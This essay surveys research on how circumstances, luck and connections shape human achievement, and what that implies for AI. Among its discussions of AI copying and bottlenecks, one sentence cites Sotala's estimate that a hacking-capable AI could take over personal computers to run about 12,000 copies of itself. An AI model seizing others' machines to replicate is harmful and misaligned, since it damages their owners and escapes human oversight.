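Circumstances are harder to study than traits, because able people seek out good circumstances, which in turn make them more able. If a scientist with famous collaborators publishes a lot, the collaborators may have helped, or they may have picked someone who would have published a lot anyway. Economists try to separate these effects with natural experiments, which are events that change people's circumstances for reasons unrelated to their talent. Where they can't find such an event, they use records large enough to compare people with the same test scores but different backgrounds.

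Some circumstances raise the total amount that people achieve, while others only affect who gets the credit. Suppose two laboratories are racing to identify a gene, and the more famous one publishes a week earlier because an editor knows its director. Its fame gets it into the textbooks, but the world would have learned about the gene at almost the same time anyway. Someone who measured achievement by counting prizes would still count fame as a cause. A company that wants an AI system to find new drugs needs whatever helps people find drugs, much more than whatever determines who gets the credit. But the two overlap, because credit brings grants and jobs that pay for later work.

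### Who becomes an inventor

Children's chances of becoming inventors depend heavily on their parents' income. *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (Bell, Chetty and colleagues, 2017) linked US patent records to tax returns and counted anyone named on a patent or patent application as an inventor. About 8 in 1,000 children whose parents were in the top 1% of incomes had become inventors by their early thirties, ten times the rate among children from the poorer half of families.

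Richer children might simply be more talented. To check this, the researchers used school records for about 430,000 children in New York City, 452 of whom became inventors. They held talent fixed, as far as a test can, by a method called reweighting:

1. Sort the children into 20 groups by their maths scores in third grade, at about age eight.
2. In each group, find the share of lower-income children who became inventors.
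3. Average these shares, giving each group the weight it has among high-income children.

The result is an estimate of how often the lower-income children would have become inventors if they had scored as well as children from the richest fifth of families.

| Children in New York City | Inventors per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Richest fifth of families | 1.93 |
| Other families | 0.52 |
| Other families, reweighted to have the scores of the richest fifth | 0.96 |

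Scores therefore explain 0.44 of the gap of 1.41, or 31%. A maths test at age eight is a crude measure of talent for invention, and a better measure might explain more. But children's scores at that age already partly reflect their upbringing, so innate talent might explain less. Scores in eighth grade explain 48% of the gap. Bell and colleagues think the share rises because poorer children fall behind during school, though they acknowledge that tests for older children may just measure ability better.

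Among children who scored in the top 5%, those from high-income families were more than twice as likely as the others to become inventors. Opportunity Insights, the research group behind the study, also reports that low-income children with top scores were no more likely to become inventors than affluent children with below-average scores. High ability thus produced many more inventors among richer children, the kind of interaction that barely appeared between ability and motivation in the meta-analyses.

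Ability and opportunity seem to multiply each other's effects, rather than lack of opportunity being a strict bottleneck. With a strict bottleneck, better scores would have done nothing for the lower-income children. Yet the reweighting, which in effect raised their average score by 0.65 standard deviations, raised their estimated rate of invention by 85%. The absolute gain was small because they started from a low base, which is consistent with multiplication. This evidence is only suggestive, since there are just 452 inventors across 20 score groups and two income groups, or about 11 on average for each combination of score and income.

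Bell and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of childhood contact with inventors, which often comes with money. Among children whose fathers were inventors, 18 in 1,000 became inventors themselves, compared with 2 in 1,000 of other children. Genes could explain that difference as easily as upbringing. But the patent office sorts inventions into 445 narrow classes. Children may inherit a general gift for engineering, but they are unlikely to inherit a gift for modulators rather than oscillators. Nearly 1 in 1,000 inventors' children patented in their father's class, and fewer than 0.2 in 1,000 in the most similar other class. If contact explains that drop, having an inventor for a father raises a child's chance of inventing by at least 35% of the average rate.

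The same pattern appears for fathers' colleagues and for neighbours, who don't pass on genes. Among adults living in Boston, those who grew up in Silicon Valley were especially likely to patent in computing, and those who grew up in Minneapolis, which has many makers of medical devices, were especially likely to patent in that field. Girls tended to patent in the same fields as the women inventors around them, and boys in the same fields as the men. Bell and colleagues estimate that moving a child from a place like New Orleans to a place like Austin, Texas would raise the child's chance of becoming an inventor by 17% to 50%.

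At the colleges that produce the most inventors, such as MIT, students from rich and poor families went on to patent at fairly similar rates. This suggests that the main obstacle for poorer children arises before adulthood and is not a later shortage of money to finance inventions. However, MIT admits only people who have already overcome many obstacles.

Contact with inventors probably does more than steer people from one field to another, which by itself would add little to the total. Children from inventive places were also more likely to become inventors of any kind, even when compared with people who had moved to the same city as adults. Disadvantage probably also kept out some people who would have been outstanding inventors. Women and people from poorer families who did become inventors received about as many citations for their patents as other inventors did. If disadvantage had screened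 out only the mediocre, their patents would have been cited more than average.

If everyone invented at the rate of white men from the richest fifth of families, the number of inventors would quadruple. The number of useful inventions would probably rise by less, because several people may work towards the same patent and people who never become inventors may do other valuable work. Even so, such opportunity seems to raise total achievement, not just redistribute credit.

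In Bell and colleagues' model, people who never have contact with inventors never pursue invention, whatever their ability. Lack of contact would then be a real example of a zero factor in Simonton's formula, and apparently a common one. An AI system also needs someone to point it towards a problem, but its operators can do that with an instruction.

### Mathematicians from rich and poor countries

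Third-grade tests can't distinguish a very good pupil from a future Newton. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) used a much harder test, the International Mathematical Olympiad. Each country sends up to six secondary-school pupils to this annual contest, which has six problems worth 42 points in total. The researchers followed all 4,710 people who last competed between 1981 and 2000. Everyone in a given year faced the same problems, so the researchers could hold talent fixed by comparing contestants with equal scores from the same year.

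The contestants from low-income countries were 16 percentage points less likely than equally high scorers from high-income countries to earn a doctorate in mathematics, and about half as likely to earn one from a top university. They also produced roughly 29% fewer mathematics papers and received roughly 43% fewer citations. Agarwal and Gaule report these gaps as 34% and 56% because they measure them as differences in logarithms.

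Each extra point in the contest, a measure of talent, was associated with about 2.6% more papers and 4.3% more citations. The loss from coming from a low-income country was therefore about as large as the loss from scoring 13 points lower, which is slightly more than one standard deviation among the contestants.

The scores also help test whether extra ability stops helping above some level. Contestants who scored higher did better in later life, and points on the hardest problems predicted success best. A gold medallist with a doctorate in mathematics was fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in the subject, as a graduate of one of the ten best doctoral programmes. Only a handful of contestants won that medal, so the exact ratio is uncertain. But a ratio anywhere near that size is hard to reconcile with the idea that more ability adds little above an IQ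 of 130, unless success in the contest itself brought opportunities.

Contestants with equal scores may not have been equally talented. Those from poorer countries might have trained harder because the contest offered them a way into a good university, although richer countries presumably had better training. Contestants from poorer countries might also have been less interested in mathematics for its own sake, and some surely chose better-paid work. When Agarwal and Gaule searched online for the medallists, those from poorer countries were no more likely than the others to have academic jobs in other fields or visible positions in industry, but a person can do valuable work without an online profile.

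The loss is much smaller than the tenfold gap among American children, probably because an Olympiad contestant has already found a teacher and a place on a national team. High-income countries have about 15% of the world's population and won 64% of the gold medals in this period. Most of the unused talent in poorer countries may be lost before anyone can measure it.

Agarwal and Gaule estimate that these contestants as a group would have produced 10% more papers and received 17% more citations if those from poorer countries had done as well as those from rich ones. Some of that gain would have been offset by losses to other people, because universities have a limited number of posts. When Russian mathematicians emigrated after the Soviet Union collapsed, they displaced some Americans. The larger gap in citations than in papers may mean that contestants from poorer countries wrote less important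 papers, or that their colleagues paid less attention to equally good ones. In the second case, part of the citation gap reflects a lack of credit rather than less important work.

### Health and money worries

Biographies and Terman's records left it unclear how far good health helps people achieve and how far success keeps them healthy. Researchers can separate the two by studying medical discoveries, which can change people's health without otherwise affecting their careers. A new treatment helps people who fall ill after it arrives, and they are presumably no more talented or diligent than those who fell ill with the same disease a few years earlier. In *Household and Individual Economic Responses to Different Health Shocks*, Lazuka (2023) uses such discoveries to estimate how far medical care protects patients and their families from the economic consequences of illness. This is a good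 design for testing whether illness itself causes the economic losses. But the subjects are ordinary households, and their losses are a poor guide to how many discoveries illness prevents people from making.

Death is the most extreme health problem, and its effect on research output can be roughly calculated. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, compiled a list of 10,349 elite life scientists in the United States, about 5% of the field. They included anyone with exceptional funding, citations or patents, members of the National Academy of Sciences, and winners of certain early and mid-career awards. Between 1979 and 2003, 248 of these scientists, or about 2.4%, died at age 67 or younger while still active in research. If none of them had died, the whole group would have produced only slightly more.

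Colleagues could have anticipated 136 of the 248 deaths, presumably in many cases because the scientist had been ill for some time. These scientists had still been publishing papers or holding grants, so serious illness does not always stop research. But such a list leaves out the people whose illness mattered most, such as someone who dies or becomes disabled at 25. The same problem limited what Cox's geniuses could show about health.

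Money worries may also reduce what people achieve. *Do Household Wealth Shocks Affect Productivity?* compares innovative workers at the same firm and in the same metropolitan area whose homes lost different amounts of value in the financial crisis of the late 2000s, so the results can't be due to differences between employers or local economies. Workers who lost more housing wealth became less productive and generated less economic value for their firms. Moves to less innovative jobs don't explain the decline, which was larger among people at greater risk of financial distress.

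Distraction is one plausible explanation. The loss in value to the firm suggests that total output fell, not only the workers' share of the credit. An AI system has no home to lose, but the finding is that people who were already productive became less so. It doesn't show that financial security would have made them outstanding.

### When a star scientist dies

Good connections might help people by giving them access to ideas or to reputation. Access to ideas raises total output. For example, a famous colleague might explain an unpublished result and so make possible an experiment that nobody would otherwise have done. Access to reputation mostly moves grants, jobs and journal space from one person to another, as when the colleague calls a journal editor and one scientist's paper takes the place of another's.

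Successful scientists choose one another as collaborators, so comparing well-connected and poorly connected people does not show what effect connections have. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang avoided this problem by studying the collaborators of 112 star scientists who died unexpectedly. They identified 5,267 medical school faculty members who had written papers with these stars, matched nearly all of them with similar scientists whose own star collaborators had not died, and compared the two groups' output before and after the deaths.

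The bereaved collaborators' output fell by about 8%. It still fell by about 5% when Azoulay and colleagues left out papers written with the star, so losing a regular co-author explains only part of the decline. The decline became clear only after three or four years, and output did not recover. This timing fits a gradual loss of ideas or funding better than grief.

The researchers checked which collaborators lost most to find out what the stars had provided. If stars mainly help by creating opportunities, then losing a star who controlled funding or was central to the scientific network should hurt more, and former trainees should suffer particularly. If stars mainly supply ideas, people working on the same problems should lose most. The percentages below are derived from the researchers' estimates.

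| Collaborators | Loss in this group | Loss among the rest | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star was central in the network | 9% | 6% | No |
| Star had a great deal of funding | 9% | 7% | No |
| Former trainees of the star | 3% | 8% | No |
| Worked at the same institution | 5% | 9% | No |
| Worked on very similar topics | 17% | 6% | Yes |
| Star was very highly cited | 11% | 3% | Borderline |
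| Only ever in the middle of the author list with the star | None | 9% | Borderline |

The last row covers coauthors who probably had little contact with the star. They had shared somewhat in the star's reputation, yet they lost nothing when the star died. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that collaborators lost a source of ideas they could not replace.

This is probably right, but the evidence for it is weaker than the conclusion suggests. Only one of the seven differences is clear. Highly cited stars have influential friends as well as good ideas, so the larger loss after their deaths fits both explanations. The researchers also weighted each paper by how often articles in its journal are cited. If a star's friends had an easier time getting into prestigious journals, losing that help would look like a decline in quality. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test whether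 stars influenced editors.

The comparison with former trainees is this study's closest measure of a mentor's value. The estimate is so imprecise that the trainees' true loss could have been about twice that of other collaborators, or zero. All of these trainees already had faculty posts and had earned their highest degree at least five years before the star died. A mentor may matter most earlier in a career, by teaching a student which problems are worth working on or writing the letter that gets them a first job.

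More recent work supports the explanation based on ideas. Si and Wang (2026) also studied the unexpected deaths of eminent life scientists, and used publications and citations to measure how intellectually distant each pair of collaborators had been. High-quality output fell significantly only among people who had been intellectually close to the dead scientist, though the most distant collaborators also published fewer papers.

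A later paper by Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, summarised in Organizations and Markets' *Azoulay on Star Scientists* (2015), examines the fields that the stars left behind. The stars' collaborators published much less in those fields, but other scientists published 8% more, and their papers were especially likely to be highly cited. Many of these scientists were new to the field.

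Outsiders had apparently been reluctant to enter the field while the star was alive. If so, some of the collaborators' earlier success would otherwise have gone to outsiders, and the star's death redistributed achievement as well as destroying some. The studies of individual collaborators therefore overstate how much connections add to total achievement, even if the connections provided real ideas. These results don't show whether science as a whole lost or gained.

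Azoulay and colleagues note that scientific techniques are often not fully written down until long after their discovery, and that they spread within close-knit teams. An AI system can read everything a star scientist has published, but without access to such teams it would miss this unwritten knowledge, which complements intelligence and adds to total achievement. It would have less need for a famous friend to vouch for it, except when it needed other people's money, laboratories or trust.

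### Luck from one paper to the next

Scientists with similar opportunities still have very different careers, and the same scientist can write one famous paper and many that are forgotten. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016) tried to separate what is due to the scientist from what varies between papers in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*. Their main results come from 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years, and they measured a paper's impact by its citations in the first ten years.

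They found that a physicist's most cited paper was equally likely to be any of their papers, from the first to the last. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize in physics for his first paper. John Fenn, a chemist, did his prize-winning work after Yale had forced him to retire. Most of the physicists published their most cited paper within about 20 years of their first, but this timing reflects only how many papers they published at different times. When the researchers shuffled the order of each person's papers, keeping the number in each year the same, the results looked just like the real careers.

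Their model of a paper's impact is a multiplicative one:

impact = Q × p

Each scientist has a factor, Q, that stays nearly constant over a career. The other factor, p, is drawn at random for each paper from the same distribution for all scientists. A highly cited paper usually needs both a high Q and a lucky draw, much as Chollet thought Einstein's success took both a genius and the right problem.

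As in the earlier five-factor example, the variances of the logarithms add up. They are 0.93 for p, the random factor, and 0.21 for Q, so luck accounts for 0.93/(0.93 + 0.21), or about 82%, of the differences between single papers. A scientist one standard deviation above average in Q gets about 1.6 times as many citations for a typical paper, while a paper one standard deviation luckier than average gets about 2.6 times as many.

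Luck matters less over a whole career because good and bad luck tend to cancel out. Averaging the logarithm of impact over n papers reduces the variance due to luck to 0.93/n. Q then accounts for about half of the differences between scientists after five papers and 82% after twenty. Luck still matters for eminence, though, because people remember a scientist's best paper rather than the average one.

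Writing more papers gives a scientist more chances to get lucky, but it has a limited effect on how often their best paper is cited. According to the model, a physicist with a Q of 1.2 who writes 100 papers can expect the best of them to receive about 30 citations, while one with a Q of 10 who writes the same number can expect about 250. Another 100 papers would double each physicist's expected total citations but raise the best paper's count by only around a fifth, which is about 7 citations for the first physicist and more than 50 for the second.

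If an AI produced far more work than a person, but the work was no better on average, its total output could grow as fast as the number of attempts while its best result improved much more slowly. An AI that could reliably recognise a promising project before finishing it would do better, because it would no longer be drawing p at random.

"Luck" is too narrow a name for p, which covers everything that differs between one person's papers, including the topic, the co-authors and how hard the person worked on each one. Anything a scientist does consistently well, such as choosing good problems, counts towards Q. The sample leaves out everyone who gave up research early. If those people tended to have low values of Q, leaving them out narrows the range of Q and makes it look less important than it is.

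Q also mixes ability with credit. In Northeastern University's *New study*, Sinatra says Q measures how other scientists perceive a person's output, and may reflect where the person studied and worked, or even their gender. Scientists with a high Q are more likely to have won Nobel Prizes, and Q predicts this better than total citations do. But prize committees may share the perceptions that raise Q. We can't tell from citations alone whether one physicist's papers were ten times as useful as another's or just drew more attention.

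### The same songs in eight worlds

To separate quality from attention, we would ideally run history several times with the same works and see whether the same ones succeed. Salganik, Dodds and Watts did this with music in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). They built a website where visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them, and download those they liked. It drew 14,341 people, many of them teenagers.

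The researchers assigned visitors at random to two groups. One group saw only the names of the songs and bands, so its members chose independently. The other also saw how many earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers divided this second group at random among eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero. Every world had the same songs and the same kinds of listeners, so any difference in a song's success between worlds had to come from chance and from listeners influencing one another.

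In all eight worlds, popular songs were more popular and unpopular songs less popular than among the independent listeners. Success was also harder to predict, because a song could do well in one world and badly in another. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, where the website listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them across a grid.

Quality still mattered. Salganik and colleagues measured it by a song's popularity among the independent listeners. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other outcome was possible. Someone who saw only one world might have concluded that its biggest hit was far better than the rest, even though a small early lead had produced much of the difference in popularity.

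The bands had recorded their songs before the experiment began, so nothing that happened in any world made the music better. Social influence changed only how listeners divided their attention. The experiment is the clearest case here of a factor that determines credit without improving the work. Outside the experiment, a band with an early hit can afford to make another album, so luck in getting credit can also help it produce more music.

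Scientists can check results in ways that listeners can't check songs, so attention may follow quality more closely in science. But researchers also see how often others have cited a paper, and they may cite it partly for that reason. If so, scientists copying one another's citations or opinions caused some of the inequality that led Shockley and Zener to multiplicative models of talent, at least the inequality in citations and prizes. Such copying explains much less of the inequality in how many papers people wrote, which is what Shockley counted.

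## Arguments about which complements AI would have

Illness, money worries, poor schooling and a lack of useful contacts all reduce what talented people achieve. An AI would avoid some of these losses because it has no body to fall ill and no personal finances to worry about. Other human needs have counterparts in software that somebody has to pay for.

### How software could escape human limits

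*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) lists ways in which a mind running on a computer might outdo a person. It covers both AI systems built from scratch and uploads, which are hypothetical software copies of individual human minds. Sotala uses the term "optimization power" for an agent's general ability to achieve its goals, which he says depends on its allies and resources as well as its intelligence.

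Some of the advantages come from speed. Over a year, a mind that thinks 10% faster than an otherwise equal rival gains more than a month of extra thinking. Fast minds could also design faster computers and then run on them. Each generation of computers would take less time than the last, until manufacturing limited the pace.

Adding processors does not always add speed, however. Sotala cites Amdahl's law, which gives the speedup from using n processors instead of one when a fraction f of the work can run in parallel:

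speedup = 1/((1 − f) + f/n)

If 95% of a task can run in parallel, a thousand processors finish it about 20 times faster. A million processors are hardly any faster than a thousand, because the remaining 5% takes as long as before. Extra processors can still help tackle a larger problem in more detail, and Sotala suggests that they might act like a larger working memory.

He describes a remedy for boredom and fatigue that Carl Shulman proposed for uploads. Someone saves a copy of the worker while it is rested and motivated, deletes the running version when it tires, and starts again from the saved copy. Today's language models already work somewhat like this, since every new session starts from the same stored parameters. But a restart also erases what the worker has learned since the copy was saved, unless somebody kept notes. The AI then loses its memory of the previous week, which nearly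 every scientist at Los Alamos had. Deleting tired workers may also be morally wrong. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider digital minds that would have very strong moral claims to resources and influence.

Copying saves even more time. According to the figures Sotala used, raising a child in the United States cost between $216,000 and $252,000 over 18 years, and a person needs two or three decades before doing productive work. A copy of a trained mind needs only hardware. The economist Robin Hanson analysed how this could affect a labour market, in articles that Sotala summarises and later in a book, *The Age of Em* (2016). Employers would copy whichever mind would do a job for the lowest wage, until they needed no more such workers. Making new copies would stay profitable until the wage fell to the cost of running the hardware. Each copy would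 be poor, though as a group they would control a great deal of wealth.

If an employer had one software worker with superb ability and every complement, it could run as many copies as its computers had capacity for. It would therefore not depend on the rare coincidence in the five-factor example.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes a speed superintelligence, which does what a human mind does but much faster, from a collective superintelligence, which consists of many minds that together far outperform any existing group. A collective needs cooperation, which is difficult for large groups of people because each member can leave the effort to others. Sotala argues that copies of a mind with the same goals and no interest in their own survival could avoid this problem. He also considers the objection that corporations and universities already combine many minds. He replies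 that adding people doesn't make an organisation think faster, and that as it grows, it becomes less efficient and small interest groups can hijack its goals.

Dwarkesh Patel, in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), describes a company staffed entirely by AIs, though he is only 25% sure this is roughly right. A company that had trained one AI to the level of its best engineer could run as many copies as it could afford. Because the cost of training would be spread over all of them, it could give each one far more training than any person gets. It could also copy whole teams whose skills fit together. Copies in different departments would send what they learned to a central model, so knowledge that now takes years to teach would spread almost at once. The company could also spend more on computing for its most important decisions, and Patel imagines Google spending $100 billion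 a year on computing for its chief executive. Companies can't copy their culture today because it depends on particular people, but a successful automated firm could start another just like itself, and markets would select among the resulting firms.

Some of these mechanisms are more certain than others. Copying a neural network takes no understanding of how it works, but merging what thousands of copies have learned without losing anything would take a good deal of understanding. Sotala acknowledges that most of the advantages on his list depend on minds being easy to understand and modify. Copying a firm also copies its flaws, as in Kremer's model. Patel expects that shareholders would find it harder than it is now to tell whether managers were serving them, because the managers would suddenly know everything while the shareholders would know no more than they do today.

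Patel also describes AIs that can do basically anything a person can do. He therefore assumes they have whatever complements all people share, and his essay shows only what copying the AIs would add.

### The human factors compared

The table gives the closest AI equivalent of each thing that gifted people often lack.

| What people need | AI equivalent | Who supplies it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
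| Health and rest | Computing power | Whoever owns or rents the hardware | Chips and electricity for every hour of work |
| Persistence | Training on long tasks, and software that retries after failures | Developers and the builders of that software | Computing power spent on dead ends |
| Motivation | An instruction | Users | People's time to choose the problem, describe it and check the result |
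| Training time | One training run, then copying | Developers | Very high once, almost nothing for each copy |
| Opportunity | Access to tools, data, laboratories and money | Owners, users and sometimes governments | Fees, security checks and waiting for equipment |
| Connections | Knowledge shared between copies, and the trust of outsiders | Developers can share the knowledge, but only outsiders can give trust | Low for shared knowledge, possibly years for trust |
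| Luck | Many varied attempts | Whoever pays for the computing power | Every attempt, plus the work of finding the good ones |

For an AI, computing power takes the place of both time and health. An AI never tires, but it runs only for the hours that somebody buys, whereas even a poor person gets 24 hours a day for free. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that the computers used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it at 10 to 100 times human speed. Running those copies would compete with other uses of the same computers, such as training the next model or running experiments.

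An AI could get computing power from sources other than its owners. Sotala estimated that an AI as good at hacking as the best malware authors could take over enough personal computers to run 12,000 copies of itself, though the number depends on a guess about how much computing power one mind needs.

Connections are harder to replace. When star scientists died, their collaborators seem to have lost mainly ideas, and copies of an AI could share ideas very easily, at least once one copy had access to the ideas that were never written down. But trust has to come from others. Uncaged Minds' *To What Extent Is Intelligence the Bottleneck?* argues that much professional work consists of being a particular person in a particular network, someone whom others can trust or blame. Where the law requires a human signature, an AI needs a person with the right standing to sign, however good its own judgement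 is.

If luck varied as much as Sinatra and colleagues found it does among physicists' papers, the best of a million attempts would receive only about ten times as many citations as the best of a hundred. The difference would be smaller if the attempts weren't independent, and copies of one model may well make similar choices.

### What would run short

If an AI had all these things, a simple extrapolation from gifted people would not apply to it, but it might still have too little of something else, like the sixth factor in the worked example.

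Amodei approaches this as an economist would. An air force needs planes and pilots, and hiring more pilots does little good once the planes run out. He asks what would run short if intelligence became plentiful, and offers five answers:

- The outside world moves at its own speed. Cells take days to grow, and trials on people can take years.
- Data may not exist. Particle physicists have many ingenious theories and too few measurements to choose between them.
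- Some systems are chaotic, so even a vastly better forecaster could see only a little further ahead.
- Laws, habits and the interests of other people stand in the way, and an AI with good values would respect many of these constraints.
- Nobody can get round the laws of physics.

Everyone faces these limits, so studies that compare people seldom reveal them.

Amdahl's law shows how much the speed of the outside world could matter. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, of which scientists spend six thinking, writing and analysing, and four waiting for results from cells, animals and patients. Doing the first part 100 times faster would cut the total to just over four years, making the project about two and a half times as fast. Speeding up that part further could never bring the total below four years. But a large population of AIs could run many such projects at once, so the number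 of new drugs could rise much more than the speed of any one project.

Amodei relies on this distinction when he predicts faster progress in biology. He thinks that about one major discovery a year, usually a technique such as gene editing, drives more than half of the field's progress, and that many more talented researchers could raise the rate tenfold or more. He gives several reasons. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could have come years earlier. The successful projects were often small and cheap, and most of the discoveries didn't depend on one another.

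These reasons are all weaker than they look. Scientists who have succeeded once get money and colleagues that help them succeed again. Amodei himself says that a lack of support from other scientists often delayed promising work, which is a shortage of trust and money, not of intelligence. The projects' low cost is better evidence, since it suggests that large budgets weren't the main constraint, but no one tells similar stories about the cheap projects that failed.

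He also expects the limits to loosen over time. Researchers might use AI to find laboratory methods that replace slow animal experiments, or to build a larger particle accelerator faster. In the CES function, the elasticity of substitution would be low at first and rise later. If so, an AI's early results would understate what it could eventually do.

The philosopher David Thorstad is less optimistic about growth. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) criticises a version of the intelligence explosion in which self-improving systems become thousands of times more intelligent than people. In Bostrom's model, intelligence first doubles after seven and a half months, but within a year and a half it has grown a thousandfold and is approaching infinity. Thorstad answers that rapid growth often stops. In 1960, for example, researchers extended the trend in world population and predicted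 that the population would become infinite by 2026. The United Nations now expects it to level off at around 11 billion.

He also argues that good ideas become harder to find because the easy ones are found first. In the United States, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell by a factor of 18, and the industry kept up its pace only by adding far more people and money.

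The chip example also shows why copying matters. If chips doubled in capacity every two years over that period, they improved about 36-fold for each doubling of research effort. If the researchers were software, chips 36 times as good could run roughly 36 times as many of them, far more than the doubling they would need. On these numbers, ideas becoming harder to find would not alone stop growth from accelerating. But the calculation leaves out factories, experiments and the physical limits that have led many forecasters to expect the trend to end, and any of these could become the new bottleneck. The decline in drug discovery supports Thorstad's argument better, because part of the cost comes from trials that more researchers can't shorten.

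Thorstad also argues only against a particular rate of growth in AI's intelligence. He allows that AI systems may have many cognitive advantages over people. A company whose AI did the work of ten thousand good scientists would achieve a great deal even if the AI never became more intelligent.

### Slow adoption

A discovery that works may still take years to change anything outside the laboratory. In their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor restated in September 2025 why they expect AI's effects to come slowly. They argue that AI does good or harm only when people use it, which first requires developers to build products, people to learn to use them, and organisations and laws to adapt. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the harm from the delay. In their view,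 an AI that improved its own design would not remove such obstacles, because the obstacles lie outside the AI.

Early figures show that generative AI had a small overall effect on labour productivity mainly because people used it so little. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan estimates that about 40% of American adults used it, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, which would raise labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. These numbers imply a productivity gain of about 25% in the hours when people used it.

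Slow adoption limits some achievements much more than others. A mathematical proof is complete once someone has checked it, whether or not any organisation changes its habits. An automated firm of the kind Patel imagines would have no staff to retrain, though it would still have customers and regulators. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in *AI as Normal Technology* that attackers can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI.

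*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, replies that within two to ten years AI systems will improve themselves until they are so capable that arguments about what AI can't do no longer matter. This follows only if greater ability can overcome the remaining obstacles. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, complain that writers who forecast sweeping change treat advanced AI as a solvent for human institutions. Their complaint is fair against anyone who doesn't explain how a clever system would get a law changed or a hospital reorganised. But it would be just as wrong to assume that such obstacles are fixed, since people do change laws and reorganise hospitals, and intelligence presumably helps them.

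### Answering questions and asking them

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, doubts that more intelligence of the current kind would produce great discoveries. In *The Einstein AI model* (2025), he predicts "a country of yes-men on servers" instead of the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that Amodei had described. Wolf recalls getting top marks throughout school and then finding that he was a mediocre researcher. He could predict what an examiner would ask but struggled to question what he had learned. Copernicus, by contrast, proposed that the Earth goes round the Sun even though this contradicted nearly everything people then knew. Developers train AI models to be helpful and test them on hard questions with known answers, so Wolf expects the models to become very good students.

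Wolf supports this with his own career and with geniuses who struggled in education, including Edison and Einstein. His examples have the same problem as Cox's, since he does not count the poor students who discovered nothing. The later careers of the Mathematical Olympiad contestants suggest instead that people who do well in exams are more likely to do original work.

Wolf also wrote in March 2025 that language models had not produced any new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts. That statement is out of date, because AI systems have since solved famous open problems in mathematics. These results don't refute his main claim, because he expected AI to produce elegant proofs and does not count them as breakthroughs of Einstein's kind. A proof answers a question that somebody has already asked. He suggests testing a model on a recent discovery it has no knowledge of, to see whether it starts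 asking the right questions.

Wolf and Amodei both cite CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes. Both say that people had known about the system since the 1980s and took 25 years to see what else it could do. Amodei attributes the delay to a shortage of talented people, and Wolf attributes it to a shortage of people who question what they know. Biologists first reported the repeated DNA sequences in 1987 but did not demonstrate until 2007 that the sequences help bacteria resist viruses. Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier published their work on cutting DNA with the system only five years later. The first clue to the sequences' role came from comparing them with published viral DNA, so part of the delay may have been a wait for data, which would weaken both explanations.

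An operator can easily tell a model to challenge accepted ideas. The model would probably produce thousands of challenges, most of them worthless, so someone would still need the judgement to pick out the few worth an experiment.

### Drive

Some critics think AI lacks the kind of initiative Copernicus showed when he proposed, without being told to, that the Earth moves. Amiri Golilarz, Penchala and Rahimi (2025), in *Bridging the Gap*, include this lack among seven basic deficiencies of current AI. They argue that AI systems act only on instruction, have no curiosity that would lead them to look for missing information, and can't revise or abandon a goal when circumstances change. They point out that people constantly reorder their goals in response to risk and failure. They also claim that making models larger won't fix this.

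Their paper compares the design of AI models with that of brains and reports no experiments. Parts of it describe how people use AI more than what AI can do. A simple program that prompted a model every morning to choose what to look into next would supply something like initiative. AI agents, which are models that use tools over a series of steps to complete a task, also look less passive than the paper suggests. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan, who are usually skeptical of claims about AI, saw growing evidence that agents can make progress on some kinds of tasks for very long periods without getting stuck or confused.

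In *Artificial Id*, Shkolnikov (2026) argues that models rely on surrounding software to decide when to start, what result to pursue, whether the result is good enough, and when to retry or stop. People still write most of the rules for these decisions, usually for one kind of work at a time. That may be why models are better at completing well-defined tasks than at doing whole jobs.

Those who expect a lot from AI can reply that it doesn't need drive if someone gives it goals. The powerful AI that Amodei describes would work independently on tasks that take days or weeks, asking for clarification when necessary, as a good employee would. The human evidence partly supports this reply. Michelangelo was reluctant to paint the ceiling of the Sistine Chapel, but he did it because a pope wanted it. In the meta-analyses of ordinary work, ability helped people with little motivation nearly as much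 as it helped people with plenty, perhaps because an employer had given all of them something to do.

Besides keeping people working, drive leads them to problems, often ones that nobody else thinks are worth pursuing. If users choose the problems for a million AI researchers, they need to find a million worthwhile ones and describe each well enough for an AI to work on it. Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt, but the prompt was many thousands of lines long. Users could instead tell an AI to find its own problems, but they would then depend on its sense of which problems matter, which an instruction can't provide.

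Shkolnikov would rather build the drive into the AI, and he has tested the idea on a very small scale. A simulated bacterium moves around a dish under a controller with only twenty parameters, far too few for reasoning. The controller has no instruction to look for food, but its clock runs twenty times more slowly near food. When its time runs out, a mutated copy of a surviving controller replaces it in the body, so controllers that stay near food leave more descendants. Over many generations, the share of time spent near food rose from about 3% to between 68% and 86%.

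So behaviour that looks purposeful can develop without reasoning or a stated goal, although Shkolnikov concedes that survival acts as a measure of success for the population. He has not tested combining such a drive with a language model.

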